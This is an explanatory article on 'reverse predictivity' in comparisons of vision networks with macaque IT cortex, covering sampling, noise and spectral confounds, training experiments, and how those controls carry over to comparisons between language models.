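The neurons were in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing that helps primates recognise objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the 1,320 main images showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference abstract on the work, reports 288 recording sites in two macaques and the asymmetry in four networks: a Vision Transformer, ResNet50v2, Inception-v3 and AlexNet.

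Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, yet many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. Reverse scores were low in two later tests on a different set of recordings. AlexNet scored 0.10 in *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (S4b1n3, 2026), which added the measure to Brain-Score, a public collection of tests, and Kostousov and colleagues got 12% for a version of ResNet-50. By contrast, maps from one monkey's neurons to another's worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry between networks and brains reflects a genuine mismatch.

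### Common and unique units

They call the units that neurons predict well "common" and those that neurons predict badly "unique". In the conference abstract, these are the top and bottom 10% of units by explained variance. CKA with the neurons was higher for the common units than for the full set, and lower for the unique units. A symmetric measure such as CKA can therefore detect the mismatch once researchers have sorted the units with a directional one.

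The macaques and 80 human participants had to tell the ten objects apart, two at a time. The top units predicted both species' performance better than the bottom units did. Similarly, the neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour.

Muzellec and Kar describe the unpredictable units as reflecting "biologically inaccessible dimensions". Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, interprets the gap as a sign that networks represent more dimensions than brains, possibly including brittle features that don't generalise. He supports this with Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images have higher reverse predictivity. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026), a study of 162 models, reports a result consistent with this interpretation.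 Models that shared more dimensions with other models tended to predict macaque IT better (a correlation of 0.74).

The behavioural evidence shows only that the unique units matter less for telling ten objects apart. A unit that responds to background texture could be useless for that task but valuable for another.

### Too few neurons

A gap can also arise between systems that encode the same information, because researchers can read every unit in a network but only a small sample of a brain's neurons. Suppose a brain area and a network layer both encode the same 100 equally strong, independent features, and each neuron or unit responds to its own random mixture of them. If researchers record 20 neurons and read several hundred units, the units predict every neuron perfectly, but the neurons explain only about 20% of the units' variance because they span 20 of the 100 dimensions.

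Symmetric scores between monkeys don't rule this out. If researchers record 20 neurons from each of two such brains, each set explains about 20% of the variance in the other. The scores are symmetric because the samples are equally small. The most direct control is to predict the neurons from a random sample of as many units as there are recording sites. In the example, that would lower the forward score to 20% and remove the gap.

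The level of the monkey-to-monkey score is more informative than its symmetry. In the example, the 20 neurons predict another monkey and the network equally well. If real neurons predict another monkey much better than they predict a network, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Kar, 2025) estimates, from eight macaques' responses to 640 images, that linear maps explain about 60% of the variance between individuals, five times the 12% for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because only the 60% includes an extrapolation for the limited sample of neurons, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides sampling is involved.

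Forward scores also look better when compared with the monkey baseline. If a network explains 50% of the variance in neural responses, another monkey's brain would explain only 60%. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, report that forward predictivity on common macaque IT benchmarks is already at about 90% of the level between animals. They propose that a network should count as brain-like only if its differences from brains are statistically indistinguishable from the differences between brains. The best networks are close to meeting this standard on forward predictivity but much further from it on reverse predictivity.

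### Noisy recordings

Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image. Researchers therefore show each image many times, average the responses over each half of the repeats, and correlate the two halves. If this correlation, called the reliability, is 0.81, even a perfect prediction of the neuron's true response would correlate at only √0.81 = 0.9 with either half. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.8, which raises the explained variance from 52% to 64%.

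This works when the noisy neuron is the target. In the reverse direction, the target is a noiseless unit and the noise is in the predictors. The Brain-Score version of the measure uses the neurons' own reliability, 0.88, as the ceiling for reverse scores. But a single ceiling can't be right for every unit, because how much the noise lowers a score depends on how the map combines the neurons.

Suppose one neuron's response is a + b and another's is a − b, where a has a variance of 0.95 and b has a variance of 0.05. If each recording adds noise with a variance of 0.1, both neurons have a reliability of about 0.91. The average of the two recordings explains 95% of the variance in a. Half the difference between them estimates b, but the noise in that estimate has the same variance as b, so it explains only 50% of the variance in b. The recordings would therefore predict only half the variance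 of a network unit that responds to b, although without noise the two neurons would determine its response exactly.

Noise can therefore lower reverse predictivity even after correction, especially for features that the brain encodes in small differences between neurons. Monkey-to-monkey maps wouldn't reveal the problem, because the recordings from both monkeys are noisy. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, call correcting for noisy predictors a major open challenge. Recording many repeats reduces the problem. Kostousov and colleagues used responses averaged over 50 presentations of each image and kept only sites with reliability above 0.7.

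### Changing the spectrum during training

Networks with different reverse scores usually differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Kostousov and colleagues instead changed one suspected cause, the spectrum, and kept the architecture, the images and the rest of the training procedure the same. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels and teaches a network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations. To this they added a penalty:

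total loss = SimCLR loss + w × |α − α̂|.

The variance along the i-th main direction is proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. α̂ is the target value for α, and w is the strength of the penalty. The study used neural recordings only after training, to score each network against the responses of 168 IT sites to 3,200 images.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty, highest α |
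|---|---|---|
| Reverse predictivity (R) | 12% | 29% |
| Combined index, 2FR / (F + R) | about 20% | 31% |
| Forward predictivity (F), implied by the index | above 40% | about 33% |

Kostousov and colleagues describe the fall in forward predictivity as modest. The last row, calculated from their rounded averages, suggests a fall of around ten points or more. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the network got worse at predicting neurons. Effective dimension also fell as α rose.

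The experiment supports a causal role for the spectrum because changing the training objective more than doubled reverse predictivity, without any neural data in training. This is stronger causal evidence than any available for language models, where studies of directional gaps have mostly compared models that were already trained.

It is less clear that the networks became more like brains. Earlier research found an α of about 1 in visual cortex, so if resemblance to the brain were responsible, reverse predictivity should have peaked near that value, but it kept rising at higher values. A simpler explanation is that the network became easier to predict. If a layer's variance follows the formula above over 2,000 directions, a linear map from 168 neurons can reproduce at most 28% of it when α is 0.5, 70% when α is 1, and 96% when α is 1.5. Reverse predictivity gives every unit equal weight,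 so these ceilings apply exactly only if the units have equal variance, but even when they don't, concentrating the variance in fewer directions lets a small sample of neurons predict more of the network's activity.

The penalty also did more than change α. Networks pushed towards roughly the original α had lower reverse predictivity than the network with no penalty, and forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on α. Kostousov and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the representations may have changed. They don't report how well the penalised networks recognise objects, which matters because a network that had learned fewer features could also be easier to predict.

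An experiment could separate these possibilities by rescaling the main directions of the trained network's recorded activations to produce the same range of α, while leaving the network itself unchanged. If reverse predictivity rose just as much, the improvement would come from how the score weights directions, not from what the network had learned.

At the highest α, the gap changed direction among the 20% of units that neurons predicted best, with a reverse score of 45% and a forward score of 37%. The reverse score is exaggerated because these units were selected for their high reverse scores. Still, at intermediate values of α their forward and reverse scores were nearly equal, which was not the case without the penalty.

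Changing the training task can also affect the gap. In *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals*, Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise objects and to predict how memorable an image is. These networks had fewer units unlike the brain's. In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks can improve prediction in both directions, whereas increasing a network's capacity or optimising it for a single task raised forward predictivity and lowered reverse predictivity. Extra units provide more inputs for predicting the neurons, but in the reverse direction they must also be predicted from the neurons.

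### Choosing a map that works between animals

The choice of map matters as much for comparing brains and networks as it does for comparing language models. Thobani and colleagues propose finding, by experiment, the strictest class of map that translates accurately between animals of the same species, which they call the inter-animal transform class. They propose using that class to translate in both directions between a network and a brain. A network passes if researchers can translate to and from it as well as they can between two animals.

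They first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of one vision network trained from different random starting points. Linear maps between the copies worked moderately well on the output of the middle layers. They worked much better on the values just before each layer's activation function, the fixed nonlinear step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. A map that undid this step, applied a linear map and redid the step was almost as accurate as a large neural network. The copies were therefore more alike than one would conclude from linear maps between their outputs.

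An approximate version of this map also beat linear maps between real mice. In human brain scans, ordinary linear maps did best, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as neurons in visual cortex often do. Linear maps from the networks to human brain scans worked almost equally well for all the networks, but maps from the scans to the networks worked clearly better for some of the topographic ones. This could mean that those networks have fewer features that brains lack, or that units that respond alike are easier to predict. The spectrum experiment has the same ambiguity. Thobani and colleagues also caution that recording only some of the neurons may affect the brain-to-network direction.

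### Applying these controls to language models

For language models, the closest equivalent of two monkeys is two training runs of one model, with the same data and design but different random starting points. *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* (2024) similarly proposes measuring a vision network's reliability by how consistent its representations are across starting points. There is no reason to expect one run to be more general than the other, so a gap between them reflects chance in training, fitting the map or choosing the texts. Five runs would give a rough idea of how large such gaps usually are. Yang and Eshraghian's two-to-one gap would be more convincing if gaps between runs of Llama-2-7B, and between runs of Mistral-7B, were much smaller.

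This baseline can't identify the cause of a larger gap between different models. Two runs of one model have the same width and usually similar spectra, so the effects of width and spectrum mostly cancel, just as the effect of recording too few neurons cancels when two monkeys are compared. When two models differ in width or spectrum, these effects no longer cancel and can contribute to the gap.

The baseline can also be a set of numbers, one for each pattern of brain response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans of eight people who viewed the same 515 images. For each person, they found the patterns of response that recurred when the person saw an image again, then checked which of these they could predict from another person's brain or from a network. Predictions from other brains recovered about 96% of the most reproducible pattern,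 and a weighted average of 87% across the top ten. In some cases, trained networks and networks with random weights were about equally accurate but recovered different patterns. Similarly, maps between two language models could score equally in both directions while each recovered a different part of its target.

Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's hidden state, and the same text gives the same vector each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A gap between two language models therefore can't come from missing neurons or noisy recordings, although a source model with few hidden dimensions has a limit similar to that of a small sample of neurons.

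This complete access would also make language models good for testing the methods used on brains. Researchers could take two training runs of one model, keep 168 random coordinates of one run's states, add noise, and measure the gap with the other run's complete states. The two runs are equally informative by design, so this would show how large a gap incomplete and noisy recording can create by itself.
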